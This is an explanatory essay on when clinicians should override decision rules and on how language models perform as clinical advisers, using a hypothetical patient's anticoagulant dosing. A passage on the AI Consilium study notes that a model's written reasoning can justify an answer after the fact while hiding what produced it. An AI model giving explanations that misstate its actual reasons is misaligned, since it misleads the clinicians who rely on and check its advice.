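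Nearly all of this research is about predictions. The panel behind Mr Hollis's recommendation also had to judge how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, and studies of accuracy can't show whether he would agree with that judgement.

### The broken-leg case

Meehl thought that clinicians should sometimes depart from the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age, subject and introversion. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would set the equation aside.

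The broken leg is a good reason for an exception because it is hard to be wrong about and nearly determines the outcome. The equation leaves it out because broken legs are so rare that the sociologist's past cases would have contained too few to estimate a weight for them.

The more accurate a rule is, the stronger the evidence needed to justify departing from it. Suppose a rule gives yes-or-no answers and is right for 80% of patients, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. A new fact makes the opposite answer more likely to be right only if the fact is more than four times as common among patients for whom the rule is wrong as among those for whom it is right. If the rule is right for 95% of patients, the fact has to be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a clinician's impression that a patient seems frail probably doesn't.

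Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many. Every patient has features that no formula includes, so anyone who looks for a difference will find one. Often the rule already accounts for that difference. For example, a doctor may worry about Mr Hollis's stroke risk because of his age, which the score already includes.

Confidence makes this worse. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel sure of a judgement when the facts fit together well, even if those facts are weak or repeat one another. For example, an old man, a fall, a bruised hip and an empty house make a coherent picture of somebody who is about to fall again, but most of that picture comes from a single fall in a kitchen.

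### What overrides do to the number of correct decisions

Suppose a rule is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician overrides it for 100 of them. The rule is right for 60 of those 100. The clinician is right for 35 of the other 40, and both she and the rule are wrong for the remaining 5.

| | Patients | Correct if she always follows the rule | Correct with her overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
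| She follows the rule | 900 | 740 | 740 |
| She overrides it | 100 | 60 | 35 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 800 | 775 |

She has changed the decision from wrong to right for 35 patients and from right to wrong for 60, so the number of right decisions falls by 25.

The rule was wrong for 40% of the patients this clinician picked out and about 18% of the rest, so she has some sense of where it fails. When it did fail, she nearly always found the right answer. She still made things worse, because when she and the rule disagreed, the rule was right more often.

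In general:

change in correct decisions = number of overrides × (share she gets right − share the rule would have got right)

Here that is 100 × (0.35 − 0.60) = −25. Overriding helps only when the clinician is right more often than the rule *among the cases she overrides*. If there are only two possible answers, either the clinician or the rule must be right whenever they disagree, so overriding helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of those cases. The same calculation applies to a guideline, a risk score or a language model's advice.

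A clinician who would be less accurate than the rule if she judged every patient herself can still improve on it by overriding it only in selected cases. Suppose the rule is right for 800 of 1,000 patients and she overrides it for 20. If the rule would have been right for 4 of those 20 and she is right for 15, the number of correct decisions rises to 811.

The count gives every mistake equal weight, although some do more harm than others. If each of the 35 rescued patients avoided a stroke and each of the 60 others had an unnecessary blood test, the overrides were well worth making. A clinician who departs from a rule for this reason should be able to say which mistake she is trying to avoid and roughly how many of the other kind she would accept to avoid it.

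Hardly anyone keeps such a count in medicine, but there is some evidence about the dose of apixaban. In 2017 Yao, Shah and colleagues published a study of anticoagulant doses in US patients with atrial fibrillation. Among patients with no kidney-related reason for a reduced dose, about 13% seemed to be getting one anyway. In those who took apixaban, the reduced dose was associated with nearly five times the risk of stroke and no clear drop in major bleeding, which doctors were presumably trying to prevent. Strokes were few, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 18, and doctors may have chosen the lower dose for patients who were already in worse health.

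The closest thing to a direct test comes from correctional services, where staff score an offender's risk and may then adjust the result. *Betting Against the Odds* (2021) describes this step, "clinical override", as important but largely understudied. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that the adjusted risk levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

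Some experts do make excellent judgements that no rule contains. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on errors of judgement and Gary Klein had spent his on the skill of people like fire commanders, and they began their joint paper expecting to disagree. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an intuition:

1. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably connected with what happens next.
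2. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Their medical example is a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Both conditions held, because infection produces early signs and a nurse who suspects it usually finds out soon whether she was right.

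Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

An anaesthetist sees blood pressure respond within minutes of giving a drug, thousands of times in a career, so her sense that something is wrong deserves a lot of weight. By contrast, psychiatrists who judge the risk of suicide over the next year have weak cues, rare outcomes and feedback that comes late if at all. Many specialties have both kinds of task. An emergency doctor finds out quickly whether a patient in front of her is getting worse, but often never hears what happened to the ones she sent home. A radiologist may not learn for months whether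 a shadow was cancer, unless the hospital makes sure to tell him. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven expertise "fractionated" and think it is the norm. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a doctor has had good feedback on the kind of judgement in question than whether she is experienced.

Stroke prevention gives doctors some of the worst feedback in medicine. The old warfarin trials suggest that a family doctor who has 30 patients with no previous stroke on the drug would prevent fewer than one stroke a year, and she could never find out which patient had been spared. But if one of the 30 bleeds, she will hear about it and know which drug to blame.

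*Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) found that doctors had about 21% lower odds of prescribing warfarin after one of their patients had a serious bleed while taking it. Their prescribing did not change significantly after a patient who was not on warfarin had a stroke. The earlier patient's bleed did not make later patients any more likely to bleed.

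A doctor also cannot rely on how sure she feels. In the trial of therapists' predictions about self-injury, there was no evidence that confident predictions were more accurate, or that therapists' predictions improved as they treated more patients.

### Overridden alerts

The rules that clinicians override most often are the alerts in prescribing software. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In the studies where reviewers judged the overrides against patients' charts, they rated 29% to 100% of them appropriate overall. Clinicians' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

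Two studies in the review show how much depends on the setting. Wong and colleagues (2018) studied intensive care, and Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied outpatient clinics.

| Type of alert | Intensive care: overridden | Of those, appropriate | Outpatients: overridden | Of those, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 84% | 83% | 77% | 92% |
| Drug interaction | 92% | 82% | 60% | 12% |
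| Kidney function | 97% | 88% | 78% | 12% |

"Will monitor" is probably a better reason for overriding an alert in intensive care, where staff take blood every day, than in a clinic, where the patient may not return for three months. Mr Hollis has kidney problems and takes ibuprofen, so he could set off both of the alerts that outpatient doctors seem to override inappropriately.

Inappropriate overrides are also associated with more harm. In the intensive care study, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, which gives the reviewers' judgements some credibility. The reviewers also agreed closely with one another, but they were working from the same charts and criteria. If Mr Hollis's doctor knew that he was about to stop the ibuprofen and didn't write it down, every reviewer might judge her override inappropriate.

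High override rates alone can't establish alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them, although many people interpret the rates that way. Suppose 100 alerts appear and 10 of them point to a real danger. One doctor reads them all and overrides the 90 false alarms. Another, worn down by months of alerts, dismisses all 100 unread. The first doctor has an override rate of 90%, with every override appropriate, and the second has a rate of 100%, with 90% of overrides appropriate. These figures are similar, but the second doctor missed all 10 dangers.

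Researchers disagree about whether a raised override rate is part of alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) includes it in the definition. It cites a British study in which nurses who saw more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who saw fewer than 10, though part of this evidence is self-reported. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) argues that an override is not the same as fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate, badly timed or wrong for the patient. The second view fits the evidence better. Fatigue is real, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit that carries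 over to true ones. But if the definition of fatigue includes the override rate, researchers cannot find out how much of that rate fatigue explains.

Doctors override many alerts without disagreeing with them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Other alerts appear at the wrong time because of their design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one for hospital admissions that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

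Override rates also depend on what counts as an override. Some doctors cancel an order when the alert appears and enter the same order again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) counted this as an override if the doctor re-entered the order within 48 hours, whereas the same team's earlier study had counted it as compliance.

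Clinicians may override an alert mainly because of the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) followed alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient's record showed earlier use of such drugs, but only 4% when it did not. Earlier use without trouble may be a good reason to continue, but it may also be a poor one, because a patient can take a risky drug for years before it causes a bleed.

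### A test for an override

Before departing from a rule, a clinician can name the fact that makes this patient an exception, explain why the rule doesn't account for it, and estimate which way and roughly how far it moves the decision. The second step rules out facts the rule already counts, and the third rules out facts that are true and new but too weak to matter.

Mr Hollis's doctor might be tempted to depart from a rule for one of the following reasons. The last is a made-up addition to his history.

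| Fact | Does the rule lack it? | Which way does it move the decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is nearly 80, so perhaps he should have the lower dose of apixaban | No. The label already counts age and sets the line at 80 | It doesn't | Keep to 5 mg |
| He has fallen once | Yes. The stroke score has no item for falls | Against an anticoagulant, but only slightly | Follow the guideline |
| He will stop ibuprofen before he starts apixaban | Yes. The software reads a medication list that still includes ibuprofen | It removes the reason for the interaction alert | Override the alert |
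| He had a bleed inside the skull last month, at another hospital | Yes. The records have not arrived | Strongly against starting now | Depart from the guideline for the time being |

The neonatal nurses would have failed this test at first, since they couldn't name what they had noticed. A hunch from someone who has had good feedback is still worth acting on, but the safest way to do so is usually to look harder, by examining the baby again, repeating the test or staying nearby. Mr Hollis's doctor has had much poorer feedback on strokes than those nurses had on infections. If she feels uneasy about him and can't say why, she could ask how he fell and recheck his creatinine before changing the plan.

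She should also write down the reason, such as "Stops ibuprofen on Friday, apixaban from Monday." This takes a few seconds, and if he mentions in March that he has gone back to ibuprofen for his hip, whoever sees him will know that the exception no longer holds.

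## What a language model's advice takes in and what it misses

The software that raised the interaction alert for Mr Hollis reads a medication list, which has no field for "stops on Friday". His doctor can type that into a language model, along with anything else she knows, including that he lives alone and is afraid of ending up in a nursing home.

Free text also lets a model take account of rare facts, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The model doesn't need a weight from past cases because its training text contains plenty about what people with broken legs can and can't do. It can also combine advice on heart rhythm, kidneys and pain relief from separate guideline panels. But a doctor who uses a model instead of a formula loses the formula's consistency.

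The model's only information about Mr Hollis is what the doctor types and what the software adds from his record. Many of the failures described below result from this limit.

### How models do without a clinician

The best-known comparison with doctors is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. It tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. For each of three points in the visit, the model and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses, using the text in the patient's record at that point. Two other senior doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

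| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right for 51 patients and the better of the two doctors for 42. By the time patients were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two, a difference that could easily be chance. Both doctors specialised in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and neither could see or question the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objects to the claim that the model beat doctors at emergency room decisions. The model gave second opinions on diagnosis, and nobody had to treat a patient based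 on them. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient before anyone knows the diagnosis.

Mr Hollis already has a diagnosis, so his doctor needs advice on management, or what to do next. The same paper tested this with five written cases and an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources, who had answered the same cases in a previous study. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter about the paper, argues that the 55-point gap between the model and the doctors can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better. One reason for caution is that a points-based marking scheme can favour long answers. A model that lists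 every sensible step will collect points that a busy doctor misses by writing down only the first few, even if she would have taken the rest in time. Another is that the test used very few cases.

In a larger test of management, Palepu and colleagues (*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, 2025) compared Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios where actors played patients over several visits. Specialists rated AMIE's management reasoning at least as highly as the doctors' and its treatment plans as more precise. But Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, 2026) quote AMIE's developers as conceding that the cases lacked much of the chart review that real care involves.

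Newer models have beaten doctors by smaller margins on harder questions. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional test has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work, and physicians wrote a marking scheme for each one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The same model scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, but OpenAI makes both that product and the test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users have had since May 2026, does about as well on health evaluations as the company's latest frontier models. That matters for doctors like the German trainees who mostly used ChatGPT without a subscription.

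The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran HealthBench Professional and four other tests on 22 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, but had no doctors for comparison. Each of the ten best models overall scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions, and they typically did worse on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. So even the newest models seem to be weakest at the part Mr Hollis's doctor needs.

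Language models also find it hard to work through a patient's record unaided. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a model has to find information in a simulated record, act on it and document what it did. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks, 46.3%, but it completed fewer than one in three consistently over three runs. The scoring is strict, since tasks have nearly seven checkpoints each on average and missing one fails the task. If checkpoints were independent, a model that passed 89% of them would complete only about 46% of the tasks.

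### Harm and omission

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whether advice could hurt someone. It used 100 cases built from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated dozens of possible actions from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or higher belonged in the plan, so leaving one out was an error of omission. Actions rated 3 or lower did not belong, so recommending one was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

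The mid-2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four medical search tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The study judged errors against a marking scheme, and no patient received the advice. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so by this measure even the worst system was better than no advice.

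More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor reading a plan can see a wrong dose on the page, but she will notice a missing blood test only if she thinks of it herself. In Mr Hollis's case, an answer might give the right drug and dose without suggesting a blood count first, which could reveal anaemia, a possible sign that he is already bleeding.

Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound. Wu and colleagues used a model to mark the answers, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being advised to. General models scored higher when the researchers asked them for complete plans, so the omissions partly depend on how much the user asks for.

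Even so, a very different test has found the same pattern in newer models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* asks models to answer questions from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance claims reviewers do. In November 2026, the highest score for accuracy was 98.9%, but the highest for completeness was 64.8%. At most 43.9% of any model's answers were complete and contained no claim that contradicted the record. Claims review differs from giving treatment advice, but both require finding all the relevant information.

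The medical search tools made the fewest severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues. General models did better than such tools in the 2026 study that EMARKETER covered, so the ranking probably depends on the questions and on how the researchers accessed the products. When Wu and colleagues typed cases in by hand, the products' answers scored lower than when they used an automated connection, though the two tests took place on different dates. A doctor who types in a case may get worse advice than the published scores suggest.

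### Facts nobody recorded and questions nobody asked

Weiner and colleagues found that clinicians often don't ask about signs that something in a patient's life is interfering with care. If the patient doesn't bring it up either, the problem never gets into the record. The record a model draws on will show that a patient's blood sugar is high, but not that someone stole his medicines.

A good adviser would ask about what a patient leaves out. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. The headache peaked within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain, but she doesn't mention this and the tool doesn't ask. It suggests tension headache or migraine and advises routine follow-up.

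The case is an illustration, but the researchers also tested language models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When they cut the history to 20% of its original information, the share of answers stating that it was too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The answers didn't include a wider range of diagnoses either. A cautious doctor with so little information would recognise that it was too early to decide and consider more diagnoses, because she could rule out fewer dangerous conditions.

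Sivanathan and colleagues cite another study, in which GPT-4o and two other models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers supplied the full description, but in fewer than 34.5% when members of the public described the problem themselves. Those models are now old. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for Atman Labs, are also arguing against letting AI triage patients with little or no clinician involvement, and they say that tools for clinicians are not their concern. A doctor knows far better than a patient which details matter, so the drop should be smaller when she enters the description. It won't disappear, because she can't enter details she hasn't asked Mr Hollis about.

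The emergency patients in the *Science* paper had already had some of this help. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that trained staff had written even the limited clinical notes available at triage. These staff had already worked out what to ask, and the model did well using their notes.

### Wrong facts in the record

Suppose the 72 kg in Mr Hollis's record was measured two years ago and he now weighs 59 kg. He would meet two of the three conditions for the lower dose of apixaban, his weight and his creatinine, and the right dose would be 2.5 mg. A model that relied on the record could apply the label correctly and still recommend 5 mg.

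An old weight looks like a new one, so this error is hard for anyone to catch without weighing the patient. Models' answers also tend to rely on false details that a careful reader might question. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or diagnosis in each prompt. Between 50% and 82% of the answers based clinical reasoning on the invented detail, depending on the model and the safeguards in place. On a separate set of 10,932 medical questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible falsehood.

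The models were most likely to accept a falsehood when it was written in authoritative clinical prose. Medical records are largely written this way, and they include diagnoses that one doctor suspected and others copied forward. A doctor who pastes in the whole record gives the model more facts, but also more of these errors.

### Wording, identity and new facts

Some details about a patient should change the advice and others shouldn't. For example, Mr Hollis's dose will change when he turns 80, but his income doesn't affect whether he needs a brain scan.

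Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of who the patient was. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients about six or seven times as often as physicians considered necessary. Since the clinical facts were identical, the patient descriptions must have caused the differences.

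The style of a message can also change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered messages from patients by adding typing errors, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4, became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. Doctors write differently from patients, but they also make typing errors, and many paste patients' messages into their questions.

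*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) examined how answers respond to new facts that do matter. It used script concordance tests, which describe a patient and a possible diagnosis or plan, then add one fact. Test-takers rate on a five-point scale how far the fact supports or weakens the diagnosis or plan, and score points for agreeing with a panel of experts. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%, which was at least as good as medical students but worse than senior trainees and experienced doctors. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, as if each new fact settled the matter. A doctor makes the same mistake when she treats one fall as proof that an anticoagulant is too dangerous.

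Companies have since replaced all these models, but the 2026 models in the study by Wu and colleagues still had trouble with irrelevant changes. For each of the 100 cases, specialists picked ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that altered the description but not the right advice. Every model scored worse on the changed cases, though the medical search tools lost less than the general models. The analysis used each system's worst score across the versions of a case. That score would fall somewhat even if the wording had no effect, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the worst of eleven tries is usually worse than the first. Whatever the cause, a doctor who asks only once can't tell whether she got a poorer answer.

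### Value judgements inside the advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anticoagulant would prevent 20 strokes a year among 1,000 patients like Mr Hollis and cause 12 serious bleeds. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke:

net benefit = strokes prevented − (bleeds caused × badness of a bleed relative to a stroke)

If a bleed is half as bad as a stroke, the drug's net effect is equivalent to preventing 14 strokes. If a bleed is twice as bad, the net effect is equivalent to causing 4. The benefits and harms are equal when a bleed is 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.7, times as bad as a stroke. The (often unstated) assumption behind "the benefits outweigh the risks" is that a bleed is less bad than that. Most patients would probably agree, but Mr Hollis's doctor can't tell whether he does from an answer that omits the comparison.

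In one example from Wu and colleagues, the question included the patient's wishes. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist, and trying to desensitise her to the drug only where intensive care was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended going ahead slowly with protective medicines. The researchers present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one, with no errors.

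They are probably right, since her wish to continue doesn't make the drug any safer and the first answer still leaves a way to get it. But in the shortened versions they print, the first answer doesn't mention what she wants, while the second relies heavily on it. Neither addresses how much danger she would accept for a chance of living longer. The marking scheme can't settle that either, because the physicians who rated the actions had to decide for themselves whether benefits outweighed harms. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and mostly reflect practice in academic hospitals.

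Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact while leaving out what produced it. If the word "frail" in the prompt tipped the answer against an anticoagulant, the explanation might include only kidney function. It is more reliable to ask for the numbers on each side, or what the advice would be for a patient who feared a stroke more than anything else.

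### Advice with conditions

When facts are missing or several plans are defensible, an answer can include what would change it. The most detailed example, from lung cancer, is MedGPT Clinical Explorer, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. The system lists the reasonable treatments, the conditions that must be met before each can go ahead, and what to do if they are not met.

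In one case, a 68-year-old's cancer seemed to have come back after surgery. The patient also had scarred lungs and needed oxygen continuously, so radiotherapy that controlled the tumour might destroy what lung function was left. The system put cautious local radiotherapy first and listed the checks to make beforehand, including a low-risk biopsy, new scans and an assessment of the lungs. It then tied the plan to the results:

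- If the results support local treatment, keep to that plan or take it further.
- If they count against it, change to gentler radiotherapy for symptoms, or to supportive care alone.
- If they leave the question open, stay with the more cautious option, delay anything stronger and reassess.

Experts who assess such cases also seem to reason conditionally. Twenty senior physicians from six disciplines wrote 240 requirements for good plans in 40 unpublished cases, and 101 of those requirements were acceptable only under stated conditions. On a 100-point scale, the system's plans scored 32 points higher than the average plan from physicians working unaided on the same case.

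That is a large gap, but the test suited the system. Plans earned points for spelling out alternatives and fallbacks, which Wang and colleagues designed the system to do. A surgeon may have a fallback in mind without writing it down. Some of the researchers also work for Medlinker, a company involved in the project. The study measured how fully a plan covered the experts' requirements, so it doesn't show that patients would live longer.

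A general model may also give better management advice if the user specifies a structure. Bokov and colleagues had eight models write second opinions on 190 published cases, once in free form and once under headings for the steps of clinical reasoning. Both times, each model first wrote separate opinions as different specialists and then combined them. A marking model calibrated against physicians' ratings rated the structured reports higher for seven of the eight models. The clearest gain was in management, where the average score rose from 2.436 to 2.740. The choice of model affected the scores more than the format did, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first on every measure. The researchers didn't test conditional advice separately, but headings probably help for a similar reason, since an empty heading makes an omission easier to see.

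Three unknown facts with two possible answers each make eight combinations, and a separate plan for each would be too much to read. A condition is worth including only if a different answer would lead to a different action. If Mr Hollis would get the same drug at the same dose whether or not he had high blood pressure, the plan doesn't need a branch for blood pressure.

### Whether a model can individualise

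Developers train language models to produce probable text, but what is probable depends on everything in the input, so adding a creatinine of 1.6 or a recent fall can change a model's advice. Critics who cite this training to doubt that a model can fit advice to one person at all therefore go too far. Sivanathan and colleagues make a version of their argument about emergencies, where the safe answer may be an unlikely diagnosis that is dangerous to miss. We can't tell from the training objective alone whether a model's advice changes in the right way when patient details are added.

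There is fairly strong evidence that models can take in the clinical facts of a patient's case. The *Science* paper used emergency cases from real patients with untidy notes, and o1 named the right diagnosis more often than either doctor. In the study by Wu and colleagues, each case had its own marking scheme, and the leading models scored higher than generalist physicians, including those who had a model to help them. Interacting problems ruled out the guidelines' standard treatment path in 63 of the 100 lung cancer cases that Wang and colleagues collected.

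However, these tests mostly measure how well a model uses facts already written down. They don't measure whether it would have found out that a patient can't afford his insulin. Because models are sensitive to irrelevant details, some of their adjustments to the individual are also mistakes. Neither a model nor Mr Hollis's doctor can learn from a trial what apixaban would do for him in particular.

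### Mr Hollis's consultation

His doctor could begin with the facts in the chart. He is 79 years old, weighs 72 kg, has atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease, has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, takes ibuprofen, and has fallen once. A competent answer based on these facts would recommend an anticoagulant, probably apixaban at 5 mg twice a day, and advise stopping the ibuprofen. Several other facts could change that advice.

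| Fact | What it could change | Would the chart have it? |
|---|---|---|
| His current weight | The dose, if he is now 60 kg or lighter | Yes, but perhaps an old figure |
| The date of his 80th birthday | The dose from that day on | Yes, though an answer about today may ignore it |
| He stops ibuprofen on Friday | When to start apixaban, and what to take for his hip | Only that he takes ibuprofen |
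| Whether he tripped or blacked out | Whether to look for a heart problem behind the fall | Perhaps just "fall" |
| A serious bleed at another hospital | Whether to start at all | Not until the records arrive |
| He forgets his evening pills | Which drug, since some need only one dose a day | Probably not |
| How he compares a stroke with a bleed | Whether the benefit outweighs the harm for him | Almost certainly not |

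She can learn most of what the chart lacks by talking to him for a few minutes. If she types it in and asks what conditions the advice depends on, a good answer might be to start apixaban on Monday, provided that he tripped, has no history of serious bleeding and can manage two doses a day. The answer should also include repeating his creatinine test once he has been off ibuprofen for a while, because ibuprofen can raise creatinine. If the level is still 1.5 or higher when he turns 80, his dose should drop to 2.5 mg. If it has fallen below 1.5 and he hasn't lost much weight, he should stay on 5 mg.

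## Choosing when to consult the model

Mr Hollis's doctor could paste his record into the model before he arrives, or wait until she has talked to him and formed a view. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency for a first estimate to pull later judgements towards it. If she reads "apixaban 5 mg" before she has thought about the case, she may never seriously consider anything else. A model's answer can also shift towards an opinion she includes in her question, which researchers call anchoring too.

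She has four main options:

| Option | Who may anchor | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model first | The doctor, on the model's answer | Probably the fastest way to consult | The model's opinion is independent, but hers may not be |
| Form a view, then ask | The model, if she tells it her view | Slightly slower | Both opinions are independent if she leaves hers out |
| Ask for a critique of her written plan | The model, on her plan | She has to write the plan, but the reply can be short | Her opinion is independent, but the model's isn't |
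| Ask only in selected cases | Depends on the order she uses | Least overall | She decides alone in most cases |

### The first trials with GPT-4

The two best-known early trials let doctors decide when to consult the model. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but later research builds on both trials.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 study in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and the other half had only the usual resources. For each case, doctors in both groups listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

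The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, though the trial was too small to rule out a gain of up to 8 points. Time did not clearly differ either. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers entered the cases.

The researchers pasted in each case with a prompt they had refined in advance, whereas the doctors typed whatever they liked. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once. Some of the gap between 76% and 92% may therefore come from what the doctors asked rather than what they did with the answers.

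The second trial, reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), tested how 92 doctors would manage five cases whose details were revealed in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

Doctors with GPT-4 also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. The extra time explained little of their advantage, which fell from 6.5 points in the main analysis to 5.4 when the researchers adjusted for time. Adjusting for the length of the answers reduced the advantage more, to 3.7 points. The marking scheme did not penalise bad suggestions, but the two groups had similar results in a separate check for harm, with 7.7% of answers rated as potentially causing severe harm with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

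GPT-4 tied with the doctors who used it, but later models probably wouldn't. In the *Science* paper, o1-preview did far better than GPT-4 on the same five cases.

### Asking first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two orders of consultation. The trial used the same six cases and scoring as the first Goh trial. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked with a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for collaborating with a clinician.

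- In the **AI-first** group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before writing their own.
- In the **AI-second** group, 43 doctors wrote their own answers with conventional resources, pasted them in together with the case, read the model's analysis, and then kept or revised what they had written.

The model could also show both groups a table of where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

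The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score.

The score without AI was 75%. It came from the AI-second doctors' answers before they consulted the model, not from a separate group. Those doctors then looked at each case again, and some people improve an answer on a second look without help, so the trial can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the model.

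The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a real decision. This is the best evidence for consulting the model first, but it is one of several comparisons, and the true difference could plausibly be as small as 1 point. Consulting the model second could also do harm. After the AI-second doctors saw its analysis, their score on these parts rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

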